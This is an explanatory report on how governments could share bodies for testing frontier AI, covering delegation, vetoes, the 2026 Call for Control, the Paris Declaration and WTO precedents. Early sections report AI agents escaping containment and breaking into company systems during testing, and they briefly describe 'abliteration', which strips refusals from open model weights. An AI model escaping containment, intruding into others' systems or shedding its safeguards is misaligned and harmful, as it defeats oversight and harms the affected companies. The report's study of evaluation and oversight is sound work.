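# Shared bodies for evaluating frontier AI when members keep a veto

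## Who tests frontier AI, and why states discuss a shared body

A shared evaluation body is an organisation through which several governments, or several AI companies, test the most capable AI systems together. Members can give it work such as designing tests, running them and publishing results, and still keep a veto, which lets any one member stop a decision. States have long let international inspectors into nuclear and chemical plants under limits that protect their secrets. In autumn 2026, heads of government took up the same idea for AI, after systems being tested at American companies broke into other people's computers that summer.

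### What a test measures

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software around it. The company or laboratory that trains the model is its developer. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what the model does with any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study its internals and retrain it, and the developer can't switch that copy off. Many developers therefore keep the weights on machines they control and sell use of the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send in text or files and get the output back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

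Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse and accidents. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring customers' accounts. An API customer gets the model and its safeguards together. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and edit it until it stops refusing, which engineers call abliteration.

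An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a tester builds a mock company network with a weakness in it, tells the system to fetch a file from one server, and repeats the test fifty times. The number of successes measures capability. If the instructions also put the payroll server off limits, the number of runs in which the system goes there anyway measures behaviour. To test the safeguards, the tester can switch them on, pose as an ordinary customer who wants help with a break-in, and count how often the system helps. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a single "safety score" would hide most of what a government wants to know. Governments drew roughly these distinctions at the Seoul AI summit of 2024. Their criteria for assessing risk, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit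 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, cover capabilities, propensities and safeguards, as well as the setting in which people use the system.

A system that passes a capability test can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed with more time or with different tools or instructions. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had left its model Claude connected to the internet during tests, and that Claude had broken into three companies' systems.

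### Who tests now

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, sixteen companies signed commitments at Seoul under which leading developers would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their own models. Developers have full access to their systems and know them best, but they also have a financial interest in the results.

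Private evaluators outside the developers do some of the testing. METR, a non-profit in California, has tested models for several developers. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would work with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Such evaluators normally depend on the developer for access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

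National institutes also test frontier models. According to Out-Law News, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain to a plan for government agencies in ten countries and the EU to test new models before and after release. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore all set up institutes to do this testing. The American and British institutes signed a partnership in April 2024 to run joint exercises and share test data, an arrangement that other countries have since copied, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Several institutes now run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), but each state draws its own conclusions from the tests.

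### The risks travel further than the legal powers

Most states have no frontier AI developer. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November 2026 that developers may build the models in a couple of places, but the risk can spread anywhere, and many countries lack the capacity to test a model made elsewhere or to handle an incident. He also cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

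The home state, meaning the state whose law governs the developer, holds most of the legal powers. It can demand documents from the company, order it to open its systems, and restrict what it shares abroad. A state that only has users, or banks that someone could hack, can do little of this. It can threaten to close its market, which gives a large state some leverage but probably very little to a small one such as Barbados.

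Home states also weigh the risks differently, because they collect much of the profit and strategic advantage but bear only part of the harm. US President Donald Trump vowed in September 2026 not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Home states do see some danger, and in the same week American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for talking about AI concerns. But a deal between the two countries would not give other states any test results.

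An exposed state could build its own institute, as Singapore has. But skilled testers are scarce, and a developer approached by thirty institutes is likely to admit only a few. A shared body would spread the cost, give developers a single counterpart, and give small states results they could not produce alone. Whether those states could trust the results would depend on who controls the body and what its testers are allowed to see.

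### Measuring, certifying and deciding

People who call for an "evaluation body" can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement about vetoes comes from confusing these meanings. The mock network is useful here too.

- Measuring means running the test and reporting the result: with safeguards off, the system fetched the file in 31 of 50 runs.
- Certifying means comparing results with a standard and vouching that the system meets it. Somebody has to have written the standard first, for example that no more than one misuse attempt in a hundred may get past the safeguards.
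- Deciding means using legal authority to allow, restrict or forbid the system's release. A government may forbid a system that holds a certificate, or allow one that failed, because it also weighs jobs, defence and what rivals are doing.

How a veto affects the other members depends on what it covers. If a state keeps only the final say on release in its own territory, the others lose nothing, because they still get the measurements. If it can also stop the measuring or withhold the results, they may get nothing. States can therefore delegate much of the measuring to a shared body without delegating any decisions.

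Politicians sometimes ask specifically for certification. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in November 2026 that companies would accept the principle of an audit and a certificate before making models available to children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The three international texts from that autumn are less clear about which task they concern.

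### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to consider founding an international body that could write standards, "enable verification" and convene states once models pass certain levels of capability.

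The Call's requests are modest compared with the three tasks. Setting standards is only part of certifying. "Enable verification" could mean a body with its own laboratory or one that only recommends methods to others. Convening states means calling a meeting, and the signatories left open what that meeting could do. They did not ask for a body that decides on release. The word "mandatory" is also odd because it appears in a request to companies, and a company can drop its own protocol whenever it likes unless a state makes it law. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime.

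Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names. Twenty-one are leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the other is Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries a day later, and some outlets wrote 22, probably because they counted people rather than countries. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign. According to Gill, 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

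The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, did not sign the appeal, and Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when it launched. Most of the signatories use models developed in other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the three developers that had disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, are all American.

Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a new UN institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. But he left the form open so that those who distrust the UN would not reject the idea for that reason alone, as InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre looked to the G7 and the G20 as smaller and more focused forums. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown.

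The sharpest objection came from people who want more control of AI companies. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could enforce existing law now and make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right about how long an agreement would take, but under his remedy other states would still have to wait for the EU or the American government to act.

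### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video. On 9 November some of them signed a declaration that, unlike the Call, has developers among its signatories. In *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands listed nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), Canada's government published a different list of six states (without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), ten companies (the same nine plus Sakana AI) and four civil-society groups. Gill spoke of 17 states and 10 developers on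 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

France, Britain and Japan, which had stayed out of the Call in September, joined this time. The American treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but neither early list includes the United States. China, Google, Meta and xAI are also missing from both.

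Most of the signatories' commitments concern measurement. They will develop a common evaluation framework with shared technical standards and tools, and they see a role for the Network in making results comparable. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. For compliance, they refer to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. Certification and decisions therefore remain with national authorities, and a developer has little to comply with on this point if its home state has set no standard.

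The developers commit outright to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but their support for independent evaluators is conditional. They offer it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories name nobody to judge what is appropriate, which in practice leaves the judgement to the developer. The reference to existing arrangements lets a company that admits few outside evaluators continue to do so. In the French presidency's account, as ABC Color relayed it, these conditions are missing and developers undertake to make evaluation by qualified independent experts easier. The leaders behind the Call had asked for access sufficient to assess the risks, but the text the companies also signed contains no commitment that strong.

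The presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Libnanews also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government can therefore sign the Declaration and still refuse to be bound by another state's view of a model.

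### Bridgetown

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and military uses of AI were off the agenda. At the close António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* also lists independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that can't manage this alone. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build up their own safety infrastructure, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

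According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the closing statement is a political appeal by the two hosts with no firm funding pledges, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Two speakers described leverage that exposed states could use without waiting for a framework. Macron argued in a video message that developers should have to agree to the Paris principles before they can enter markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her country to have the right to cut off any model it buys, as a condition of the purchase. A government could write that clause into a contract on its own, but it would still need someone to tell it when to cut off the model.

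## Delegation: which powers a state can hand over

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) uses the term for cases where two or more states grant an international body authority to decide or act. Barbados would not be delegating in this sense if it hired a consultant to tell it when to cut off a model, but it would be if it joined other states in giving that job to a common body. The body can be small, temporary or even private. The paper mentions that the EU made its member states follow accounting standards from a privately funded board. The body's output doesn't have to be binding, so states that let it test models and publish advice have still delegated, even if every one of them may ignore the advice.

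States can also cooperate without delegating. Leaders at a G7 summit talk and sometimes agree, but they haven't given the group any authority beforehand. A promise isn't delegation either, and most of the Paris Declaration consists of things the signatories say they will do themselves. Governments often prefer to cooperate informally. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that informal groups suit states that need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. The national institutes in the Network cooperate in roughly this way.

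States pool authority when they decide together under a rule that lets some members outvote others. Suppose ten states run an evaluation body and seven vote to test a certain model. The other three have lost control to their fellow members. If the ten instead let the body's director pick the model, all of them have lost some control to the staff. Bradley and Kelley count both cases as delegation, since even the three outvoted states had granted authority to the group. Pooling and delegation are better kept separate when discussing vetoes, because a veto in the council protects a state from the other members but not from choices the staff make without a vote.

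In orchestration, a body works through willing intermediaries that it can't command. It might publish a test and offer training and computing time, in the hope that national institutes, universities and non-profits such as METR will run the test. No state gives up anything, and the intermediaries can stop whenever they like. The literature review *International AI Institutions* leaves open whether a new AI organisation should be centralised or should orchestrate the work of others. Orchestration is probably enough for spreading good methods, but it is a poor way to test a model whose developer refuses, since the intermediaries have no more right of access than the body has.

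### What kinds of authority there are

Bradley and Kelley sort delegated authority into eight types. Research and advice authority lets a body gather information and make recommendations. Monitoring and enforcement authority lets it check whether states keep their commitments, and sometimes punish those that don't. Regulatory authority covers the detailed rules that fill gaps in a treaty, while legislative authority covers changes to the treaty itself and new binding orders. Adjudicative authority lets a body settle disputes. Agenda-setting authority lets it put a proposal before states or keep them from considering one. Policy implementation means running programmes and spending money, and redelegation means passing a task on to someone else.

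An evaluation body that tests models with the developer's consent and reports the results needs research and advice authority, some implementation authority to run a laboratory, and perhaps the power to redelegate so that it can hire outside testers. If it also writes the standard that models must meet, it needs regulatory authority. If it checks whether governments enforce that standard at home, it needs monitoring authority. These powers differ greatly in political terms, even though one body could hold all of them.

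*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) draws on the UN's treaty collection and finds some form of delegation in almost half of international agreements. But states most often delegate dispute resolution, which isn't what the leaders at Paris and Bridgetown were asking for.

### Why states delegate

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the properties that make formal organisations useful. Centralisation means a standing organisation with its own staff and procedures. In an evaluation body, the people who tested one model in March would still have the same mock network in June, so they could compare the next model with the first. Independence means that the staff can act with some autonomy, and often neutrally, within a defined area. An American company may not want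 to show its model to the French institute, and the French may not believe the American institute's results. A body that belongs to neither country is more likely to be shown the model and to have its results believed.

Bradley and Kelley add that delegation reduces how much states have to negotiate. States that can't settle every detail in advance can let a body decide questions for them as they arise. This matters for AI evaluation because developers release models much faster than governments conclude agreements, and ten foreign ministries can't negotiate the settings of each test.

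### How staff drift, and what members can do about it

Political scientists borrowed principal-agent theory from economics to describe what can go wrong when a principal grants authority to an agent to use on its behalf. According to *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006), the grant has to be limited in time or scope, and the principal has to be able to take it back. The agent can shirk, which means making too little effort, for example by running last year's tests again because new ones are hard to build. It can also move policy towards its own preferences, which is called slippage. Evaluators who think that AI companies are reckless might pick the most alarming setting for every test, and evaluators who hope for a job at one of those companies might pick the least alarming.

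The developer can expel the evaluators, but it isn't a principal by this definition because it never granted the body its authority. Hawkins and colleagues treat such actors as third parties, who may lobby the principals or try to influence the agent directly. A company whose cooperation the body's staff need every week is well placed to influence them directly.

Members have several ways to keep the staff in line, and Bradley and Kelley go through most of them:

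- They can write a narrow mandate. The trouble is that a mandate to test for biological weapons, say, would have left out the break-ins of summer 2026.
- They can demand regular reports, require approval for certain steps, and hire and fire the staff.
- They can hold back money. The United States refused to pay its UN dues in the 1990s until the organisation reformed.
- They can leave. In 2005 the United States withdrew from a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights.

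Supervising an agent takes resources, which Hawkins and colleagues count as part of the loss from delegating. They also distinguish discretion, which principals grant on purpose, from autonomy, which is the freedom to act that an agent still has after all the controls are applied. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. An AI evaluation body could easily end up in the same position, with wide discretion in its founding document but pressure from members whenever a result is due.

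Members may also lose some control before the body exists. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how staff of existing organisations regularly help states design new ones and gain discretion in the process, even when they openly oppose what the states want. If UN officials draft the framework that Guterres asked for, governments might want to read the draft mandate closely.

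It is unclear whether disagreement among states makes delegation more or less likely. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation when states want different things. Koremenos found that states hand authority to outside bodies more often when there are many parties and they differ from each other. Both can be right if disagreement makes a common policy-maker less useful to states but a referee more useful. An evaluation body that only measures is closer to a referee, so rivalry between the AI powers may be less of an obstacle to delegation than people assume.

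### An agent that nobody controls

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote about European regulators, thought that tight control can defeat the purpose of delegating. Governments sometimes delegate because people wouldn't otherwise believe their promises. An agent that takes their orders is no more believable than they are, so in these cases he favored something closer to a trustee, which governments can't instruct. The standard example is a central bank, because people won't believe a promise of low inflation from a finance minister who can order a rate cut before an election.

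States have occasionally limited their own control over a body they created. Bradley and Kelley cite the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, whose funds the two governments allocated so that it could work as independently as possible.

An evaluation body needs some of both. Its members have good reason to control what it spends and which broad subjects it works on. But if a home state can cut the budget in the week when its own company's model does badly, a good result for that company is worth very little, even if the staff are honest. It would make more sense for members to set the budget for several years at a time and keep out of individual results. The drawback is that a trustee can be wrong and nobody can overrule it. This is less of a worry for test results than for interest rates, because another laboratory can repeat a test if it has the method and the access.

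### What 72 organisations look like

In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) compared 72 organisations as they stood in 2010. They read treaties, statutes and rules of procedure and scored each organisation from 0 to 1 on delegation and on pooling. The delegation score covers nine powers of the secretariat, such as drafting the budget, proposing policy and starting the suspension of a member. The pooling score covers six kinds of final decision, including policy, the budget and the admission of new members. An organisation scores high on pooling if a majority can decide, the decision binds every member, and no state has to ratify it first.

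The two scales are almost uncorrelated (0.02). Members of the International Maritime Organization decide a great deal by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly support the committees. In the Andean Community, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, while the governments keep a veto over final decisions. A strong secretariat can therefore coexist with a full veto. No secretariat in the 72 organisations takes the final decision on policy, the budget or appointments.

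Hooghe and Marks then ran a regression to see which organisations delegate and pool more. The main coefficients are standardised, so their sizes are comparable:

| Feature of the organisation | Delegation to staff | Pooling among states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers more policy areas | +0.079 | −0.045 |
| Has more member states | +0.146 | +0.169 |
| One member much more powerful than the average | −0.121 | −0.016 (not significant) |
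| Share of variation that the whole model explains | 24% | 65% |

An organisation with a single policy area typically lets its secretariat take the initiative in one or two of the nine areas, and one with twenty policy areas in four or five. But pooling decreases as the number of policy areas grows. An organisation with one policy area typically gives up unanimity for three or four of the six kinds of decision, and one with twenty for only one. Hooghe and Marks think governments fear being outvoted more when an organisation's decisions reach further into domestic politics. Organisations with three to six members typically require unanimity for everything, while those with global membership drop it for at least two or three kinds of decision.

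In a club of five states that only tests AI models, the small membership favours unanimity, and the small membership and narrow task both favour a weak secretariat. A UN organisation for AI policy in general would probably have a stronger secretariat. Its large membership would favour majority voting, but its broad remit would make that less likely. Majority voting is most likely with a narrow task and a large membership, as in the Universal Postal Union, which decides its budget and policies by simple majority. The third row of the table suggests that members of either kind of body would delegate less if the United States joined alongside many small states.

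OTIF, which coordinates rules for international rail transport, had 47 members in 2010, and they were unusually willing to decide by majority vote for an organization of its size. Hooghe and Marks attribute this to the kind of problem OTIF deals with, since incompatible railway rules do every member a lot of harm and a state that is outvoted on them loses little. Agreeing on a common format for reporting AI test results is a problem of this kind, but granting a right to examine a company's model weights is not.

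I wouldn't rely heavily on these numbers for an evaluation body. None of the nine questions about the secretariat covers whether staff may inspect, test or publish, so a laboratory could score close to zero and still run every test. The model explains only a quarter of the variation in delegation. The sample also leaves out most organisations with fewer than 50 permanent staff, and a new evaluation body might well be that small. A founding design can also change. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) later scored 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010, and *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations* (Lenz, 2018) reports that around four in five of them changed how much they delegate or pool in that time.

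### Seven powers in one evaluation

The earlier example of the mock company network illustrates what a state would give up in practice. A developer is about to release a model, and ten states, including the developer's home state, share an evaluation body. Somebody has to choose this model, set the test, get access, run the test, interpret the result, publish it and act on it.

| Power | What a state loses by delegating it | What the body loses without it |
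| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the model | It can't keep its own developer's model off the list or move a rival's model to the top. | It tests the models that people volunteer, which may not be the worrying ones. |
| Setting the test | It no longer decides which dangers come first. The staff may test for break-ins while the government worries about children. | Members or developers can pick a test that they expect the model to pass. |
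| Obtaining access | The home state loses control over who sees its company's secrets. A state without a developer loses almost nothing. | It has to ask the developer and take what it gets. |
| Running the test | Very little if it keeps its own institute. If it closes the institute, it loses the people who could check the body's work. | It depends on other people's runs and can't tell how hard they tried. |
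| Interpreting the result | It can't be the first to explain that 31 successes in 50 are nothing to worry about. | It hands over a bare number, and each government and company adds its own meaning. |
| Publishing | It can't delay bad news or hold back details that might help an attacker. | A member can bury a result, and outsiders can't tell a failed test from one that never took place. |
| Acting on the result | It loses the final say on release in its own territory. | It can still measure, but its findings may change nothing. |

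States can lose very different amounts by delegating the same power. Bradley and Kelley point out that the Dominican Republic and Iran accept the same limits on nuclear weapons in theory, but only Iran had any prospect of building them. Similarly, Barbados would lose almost nothing by signing over access to every frontier developer on its soil, because it has none, while the United States would be giving up access that other states want.

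The powers also depend on each other. A body that may choose any model and design any test still can't test a model it has no access to, and results it may not publish are no use to states outside the body. A state can therefore delegate six of the seven powers and still control the outcome through the one it keeps. Readers of a proposal for such a body should check which power it leaves out.

### Is measurement free?

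Some legal scholars would reject the claim that states can delegate the first six powers, keep the seventh, and leave their sovereignty intact. Hathaway (2008) describes a group, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, who see international law as a threat to state sovereignty. Bradley and Kelley, by contrast, observe that sovereign states routinely make agreements with one another, and that delegation can give a state more control over what crosses its borders. That control would benefit a country worried about models from abroad.

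Legally, the claim mostly holds, because a state that may ignore a test result keeps its right to decide. But if the body can force a developer to give it access without the home state's consent, that state has given up some of its ordinary public authority over a company on its territory. Bradley and Kelley single out monitoring that physically intrudes on a state's territory as reducing its autonomy, and a compulsory laboratory visit would be monitoring of this kind.

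A body that can't bind its members can still put political pressure on them. Bradley and Kelley call grants of this kind of authority "soft delegation". In May 2006, the UN Committee against Torture called on the United States to close its detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. The comment got a great deal of attention, although the committee couldn't enforce it. If a shared body reports that a model went to a forbidden payroll server in 20 of 50 runs, a government that allows the release anyway will have to explain itself. Most supporters of such a body would say that its purpose is to create this pressure.

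Advice can also gain legal force later. The Codex Alimentarius Commission publishes non-binding food standards, but a World Trade Organization agreement later made them the default, so a state with stricter rules had to produce scientific evidence of a risk. The EU lost a case about hormones in beef on this point. A future trade agreement could do the same with AI tests, so a state that had agreed only to testing could face legal consequences from the results. Similarly, the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under a consular protocol in the 1960s, and left the protocol in 2005, after the court had begun using it in the late 1990s to rule on American death-penalty cases.

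A state that delegates measurement keeps the right to decide, but "intact" is too strong a word for that right, because delegating makes some decisions harder and the state can't know in advance how much harder. This drawback is small for a state with no developer but serious for a home state, although a home state can limit the damage by keeping the right to leave.

### Choosing the test is already politics

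A more awkward objection is that measuring and deciding don't separate as cleanly as the table suggests. A standard that lets one misuse attempt in a hundred past the safeguards depends on a judgement about how much misuse people should tolerate, which experiments can't settle. Choosing which dangers to test for is also political. If a body tests for break-ins every month but never for the manipulation of children, ministers will discuss break-ins rather than manipulation.

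Even technical settings matter, because whoever decides how many test runs to pay for also helps decide which failures governments will hear about. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, independently each time. The chance that fifty runs show nothing is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With five hundred runs, it is under 1%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", as quoted in *International AI Institutions*. The same review reports concerns that a scientific commission on frontier AI could become politicised, and that researchers would struggle to reach a consensus about future risks.

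The shared body can leave thresholds to its members. If it publishes its method and reports that a model's safeguards failed in 3 of 200 attempts, Norway can refuse the model at that rate while another government accepts it.

Delegating the choice of tests is harder to defend. Members could draw up the list of dangers and leave the staff to design a test for each. This leaves the political choice to politicians, but it also lets a government with something to hide strike an item off the list. A better rule would let any member add a danger but let no member remove one. The list would then grow until the tests cost more than the budget allowed, and somebody would have to decide which to drop.

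## Vetoes: where they sit and what they block

If all members must agree on which danger to drop from testing, a single government can veto every candidate. The staff then have to cover every danger with fewer tests for each, which may be the outcome every member likes least. A veto can only block a change, so what members get instead depends on the default, which is what happens when they decide nothing.

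Procedure determines how easy a veto is to use. The World Trade Organization's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* counts a decision as made by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government must therefore attend and object openly to use its veto. Three governments that can block a decision only by voting together have a blocking minority, but none has a veto of its own.

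In an evaluation body a veto can apply to six kinds of decision, with different defaults:

| Veto over | What one member can stop | What happens in the meantime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | A new danger on the list, or a stricter standard | Staff keep testing for last year's dangers. |
| Budget | Next year's money | Last year's budget continues or the money runs out, depending on the founding text. |
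| Appointments | A new director or a new panel of experts | The post is empty once the old term ends. |
| Start of a test | The test of one particular model | Nobody has a result, so nothing can leak either. |
| Publication | The report | The staff know the result, and so perhaps do the members, but outsiders don't. |
| Consequences | A joint ban, warning or sanction | Each government does what its own law allows. |

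The first three vetoes work slowly and affect every model. A member can use the next two to protect one company's model in the week before its release. The sixth, a veto over appointments, has done the most damage at the WTO, though it looks the most harmless.

### Leaving, refusing and opting out

A government without a veto can still leave the body. The United States withdrew from 66 international bodies early in President Trump's second term, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. When a member leaves, the body loses its money and cooperation, but the other members can carry on. A government can also stay and disobey, for example by turning inspectors away. The other members can then point out that it has broken a promise, whereas a government that uses a veto is acting within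 the rules.

An opt-out exempts only the member that uses it. If ten states agree on a limit for failed safeguards and Norway opts out, the other nine still apply it. But if the United States opts out of having American models tested, the other members lose the results they probably joined for. Although this is legally an opt-out, it works for them like a veto over the start of a test.

### What unanimity costs

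In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by two drawbacks. The first is the harm people suffer when others decide against them. It falls as a rule requires more votes, and it disappears under unanimity because nobody can be outvoted. The second is the effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply close to unanimity because the last few people to agree know the others need them and can ask for something in return. The best rule minimizes the two combined, so it should differ from one kind of decision to another. By this reasoning, a majority is good enough for the format of test reports, while a home state will want a veto over access to its company's weights.

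George Tsebelis, a political scientist, used the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement a change requires. In *Veto Players* (2002) he argued that adding a veto player never makes change easier, and that whether it makes change harder depends on how far the new player's preferences are from everyone else's. Thirty states that buy all their AI abroad may want much the same things from a testing body, so their thirty vetoes could easily block fewer changes than a single American one.

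As a simplification, suppose that each member agrees to a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All n members then agree with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 members. The probability falls to 32% for 22 members, the number of names on the Call for Control at its launch, and to 19% for 32 members, the number of states that had signed by 20 November. For 32 members to agree nine times out of ten, each would have to agree 99.7% of the time. One test may also need several unanimous decisions. If ten members have to approve the test, its budget and the publication of the report in separate votes, all three pass 21% of the time.

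Real votes aren't independent. Diplomats consult each other first and rewrite or withdraw proposals that would fail, so most proposals that come to a vote have already passed this screening. Governments also trade support on one matter for support on another, and they follow their allies. If the ten members vote as two blocs of five, and each bloc agrees with probability 0.95, the chance of unanimity rises from 60% to 90%.

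Dependence can also make things worse. Suppose nine members each agree with probability 0.95, but the tenth is the home state of the model in question and agrees with probability 0.2. The chance that all ten agree is then 13%. Trying again doesn't help much either, because a government with a reason to object still has that reason next month. If members decided at random each time, three attempts at a 60% chance would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The simple calculation therefore underestimates the chance of agreement when governments want roughly the same thing, and overestimates it when a single government has a lot to lose.

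### Reverse consensus

Before the WTO opened in 1995, a country accused of breaking the trade rules could block the panel that was supposed to judge it. If it let the panel go ahead and lost, it could still block the ruling, because each step needed the consent of every country, including the accused. The United States complained about this throughout the 1980s and threatened to impose sanctions unilaterally.

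The new organisation turned the rule round. Under reverse consensus an action goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it. Under the WTO rules this applies at four points in a dispute:

- The members set up a panel at the latest at the second meeting that has the request on its agenda.
- They adopt the panel's report within 60 days of receiving it, unless one of the parties appeals.
- They adopt the report on an appeal within 30 days.
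- If the loser doesn't comply in time, they authorise the winner to retaliate, normally within 30 days.

Members can stop any of these steps only by consensus, which the winning side would have to join against its own victory. The losing side can still object. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. The objection can only delay the panel until the next meeting at which Brazil asks for it.

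An evaluation body could use the same rule for publication. A report would come out on a fixed date unless every member, including those most exposed to the model, agreed to hold it back.

### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

Reverse consensus applies to the rulings but not to the appointment of the people who make them. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Its members serve four-year terms, which WTO governments can renew once, and three of them hear each case. The WTO rules require governments to fill vacancies "as they arise", but governments do so by ordinary consensus, so one objection is enough to keep a seat empty.

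The United States blocked every new appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body until too few members were left to hear a case. The body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). The European Union says guaranteed access to binding, two-tier dispute settlement ended on 11 December 2019 (*EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*, 2026). At the regular Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) meeting in November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the seats. The United States rejected the proposal, the 102nd of its kind, as it had all the others.

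The empty seats also undid much of the reverse consensus on panel reports. Members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and leave the report unadopted. The USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describe the reverse rule as applying "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first". This restores the losing side's old veto, which the United States and most other members can use. The United States did so in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

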